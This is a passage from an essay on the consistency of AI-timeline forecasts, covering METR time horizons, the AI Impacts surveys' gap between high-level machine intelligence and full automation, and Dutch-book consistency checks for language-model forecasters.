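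Some panelists may have allowed for a break in the trend without predicting one for any particular year. A panelist could expect seven-month doublings and still have a median of 2030 if she thought growth would probably stop before September 2027. But she would have to put the chance of it stopping at 38% or more each year. Under Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has only a 17% chance of ending within those 17 months.

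Another explanation is that the two questions use different tests. On METR's fitted curve, a system with an 80% horizon of exactly 8 hours succeeds less than 80% of the time on longer tasks, so its overall success rate on tasks of "8 hours or more" would be below 80%. If those tasks were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 8 and 32 hours, the system would need an 80% horizon of about 16 hours to reach 80% overall. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and this estimate uses that ratio to set how steeply the curve falls. With 16 hours as the target, the experts' implied doubling time after 2026 shortens to between 16 and 21 months.

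A panelist may also have pictured ordinary software jobs instead of METR's tasks. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance software job and a model's success at it, even though price should be a fair guide to how many hours the job takes. A panelist thinking of such jobs couldn't get her answer from METR's chart.

METR may also publish no figure. It warns that it lacks the capacity to measure every model and may skip some releases, and in April its suite still had few tasks longer than 8 hours. A panelist who thought the answer depended on METR's chart could sensibly have added a year or two to their forecast to allow for this. METR published longer tasks in November, so this is less of a worry now, but panelists in April couldn't count on them.

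Together, these explanations could account for part of the slowdown, but hardly all of it. Perhaps many panelists answered each question on its own and never worked out what the two answers implied together. Todd, a member of the panel, differed from its median. His forecast of 6 hours, from a baseline of 1.5 hours, exactly matches the 4.2-month trend.

The institute could settle the matter by showing each panelist the doubling times her answers imply and asking whether she stands by them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach in a survey. It included coherence checks, let participants update their answers, and tested how much the results depended on the checks.

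### Questions that only look alike

Forecasts that seem to give different answers to the same question may be answering different questions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's post defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A forecaster could coherently give these two milestones different dates.

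The institute's first report on the panel also had a wording problem. The institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for what had happened. The report described their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose a panelist is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "slow progress". Her predicted share is 60%, but her probability that slow progress will be the most popular answer is 100%. After readers pointed out the difference, the institute revised both the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

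### Every task, or every occupation

The largest known conflict between two wordings comes from the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016. Some participants estimate when AI will reach high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when labour will be fully automatable, meaning for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

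An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation can't come later than high-level machine intelligence. In the researchers' answers, however, full automation comes decades later.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation | Gap | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
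| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

AI Impacts published its newest survey results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey probably under-represented staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger 2023 survey, whose 2,778 participants gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 774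 of them answered the question about full automation.

In all three surveys, the wait for full automation was about four times the wait for high-level machine intelligence. The gap has nearly halved since 2022, but both dates have moved closer to the present, so the smaller gap may not mean that researchers are becoming more consistent. Whatever causes the difference seems to have persisted despite a great deal of news about AI.

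Real disagreement between researchers can't easily explain the gap. AI Impacts notes that individuals disagreed a lot, but if the two groups were alike, optimists and pessimists would be equally common in both, and the averages would come out in the right order. The gap must come mostly from the questions. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large, but thinks the definitions and the way it asked the questions may contribute.

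Perhaps people read "full automation of labour" as a forecast about actual jobs. AI Impacts defines both milestones by what machines could do, yet Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists in AI forecasting can read it this way, survey respondents could too. Someone who thinks that machines will be able to do every job by 2042, but that laws and customs will keep people employed until 2098, has coherent views but has answered a different question from the one she was asked.

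People may also picture a task as something short and separate, such as translating a page, and an occupation as everything that connects such tasks. The order of the survey's questions encourages this, because participants who are asked about all occupations must first estimate dates for particular jobs and think of one that would be among the last to be automated. A researcher who has just been thinking about surgeons will probably give a later date than one who has been thinking about "tasks".

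Neither reading makes 56 years plausible as a forecast of what machines can do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people and then have little effect for several generations, while AI systems do the AI research. This is a strong objection to anyone who holds both dates and understood both definitions, but that may describe few respondents, since none had to compare the two dates.

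The published dates also depend on calculations that respondents never see. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. If someone gives 10%, 20% and 35% for three dates, the fitted curve determines when their probability reaches 50%. Adamczewski pools the two milestones and finds a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Readers can't tell from the pooled result that the two questions got very different answers. Fitting different curves might move the 2098 date by years, but is unlikely to remove a gap of half a century.

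A similar contrast appears when people consider their own work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, where the study was done.

| Expectation for 2030 | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% of adults | 91% |
| AI can do at least 80% of the respondent's current work | 5% of workers | over half |

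These answers can all be coherent, because a machine might make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to do a plumber's work. Abilities do vary that much. METR's note on time horizons reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software, and about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world. But uneven abilities don't make the answers to AI Impacts coherent, because high-level machine intelligence already covers every task, including a plumber's.

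### Putting a price on inconsistency

A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish slightly incoherent sets of forecasts from badly incoherent ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the Dutch book argument to score incoherence by how much a trader could be sure of winning from the forecaster.

In their version, the forecaster runs a market on each question and opens it at her own probability. A trader can move the price to any level. If he moves it from p₀ to p₁, he receives ln(p₁/p₀) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) dollars if it is false, and he pays if the figure is negative. The score is the largest profit he can guarantee himself across all the related questions. His profit is limited because the price moves as he trades, whereas a bookmaker facing fixed prices could repeat the same sure bet indefinitely.

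For the forecaster who gave 80% to "the trend holds through 2030" and 40% to "the trend breaks by the end of 2030", the trader does best by moving the first price to 71% and the second to 29%, so that they add up to 100%.

| Trade | Trend holds | Trend breaks |
|---|---|---|
| "Holds" from 80% to 71% | −$0.119 | +$0.371 |
| "Breaks" from 40% to 29% | +$0.168 | −$0.322 |
| Total | +$0.049 | +$0.049 |

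For a claim with probability a and its denial with probability b, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

V is zero when a and b add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Answers of 50% and 51% score only about 0.0001, so a little noise doesn't count as a failure. The same gap scores higher near certainty. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057, more than five times as much as 50% and 60%. That seems right, since giving a claim 89% implies 11% for its denial, which is eleven times the 1% given.

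Readers can apply the same measure to people. Suppose a researcher gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and a 20% chance that every occupation would be automatable by then. A trader could guarantee a profit of about 0.105, ten times the threshold. But the medians of Ana, Ben and Chloe would score about 0.51 even though none of them had made a mistake, so the score is meaningful only when all the answers come from one forecaster.

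The method suits language models because a program can ask them thousands of related questions, each separately. Paleka and colleagues took questions with known answers from prediction markets and news articles, then used a language model to turn them into sets of related questions, such as a claim and its denial. They used ten rules to test forecasters built from eight 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini.

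The forecasters often failed these checks. On questions from prediction markets, o1-mini exceeded the threshold on 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 41% of the conditional checks. It did better when one claim followed from another, failing 27% of those checks. The forecasts for the two milestones in the AI Impacts surveys break the same rule. These models are now old, and the rates may be very different for current ones.

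### Consistency and accuracy

The more interesting result concerns accuracy, which the researchers measured with the Brier score. If consistent forecasters are also accurate ones, people could judge a forecast for 2040 today. The correlations between inconsistency and error were these:

| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
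| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on conditional forecasts is strongly linked to accuracy in both sets of questions. On the news questions, however, the forecasters who contradicted themselves more when judging a statement and its negation were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

Few forecasters were tested, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and consistency. For comparison, they correlated forecasting error with the models' error rate on a general knowledge test, and got 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten checks together correlate with forecasting error only slightly more strongly than that. The conditional check correlates a good deal more strongly, but picking the best of ten checks after seeing the results usually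 overstates its correlation somewhat.

They also tried to improve a forecaster by correcting its inconsistencies. For each question, their program generated related questions, collected the forecasts, and replaced them with the prices the trader would have moved them to. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

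This isn't surprising, because the trader's prices are a compromise between the forecaster's own numbers and contain no new information about the world. If someone gives 80% and 40% when the right answers are 95% and 5%, the correction to 71% and 29% makes the first answer worse. A trader who found forecasts of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation would settle on a date between them, but the true date could be earlier than both.

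### What a perfect score leaves out

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks on negation and paraphrase. She passes seven of their ten checks in all. She fails where forecasts have to be multiplied, because 50% of 50% is 25%, and this may partly explain why the conditional checks track accuracy best.

A forecaster who is certain, for no reason, that every trend will break tomorrow does even better, with a perfect score on all ten. So does a forecaster whose answers are coherent but all depend on one mistaken assumption, such as an outdated doubling time.

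The checks also compare only forecasts made at the same time, so a forecaster who predictably raises her estimate a little every month may still pass each one.

The slowdown in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would also pass. If one expert had given all three figures (1.5 hours in April, 3.4 in December and 8 by 2030), no trader could make a guaranteed profit by betting against her, because the horizon rises from each date to the next and the probability axioms don't limit how fast it rises. Someone would have to calculate the doubling times to see that she has forecast a break in the trend, and could then ask her what should cause it.
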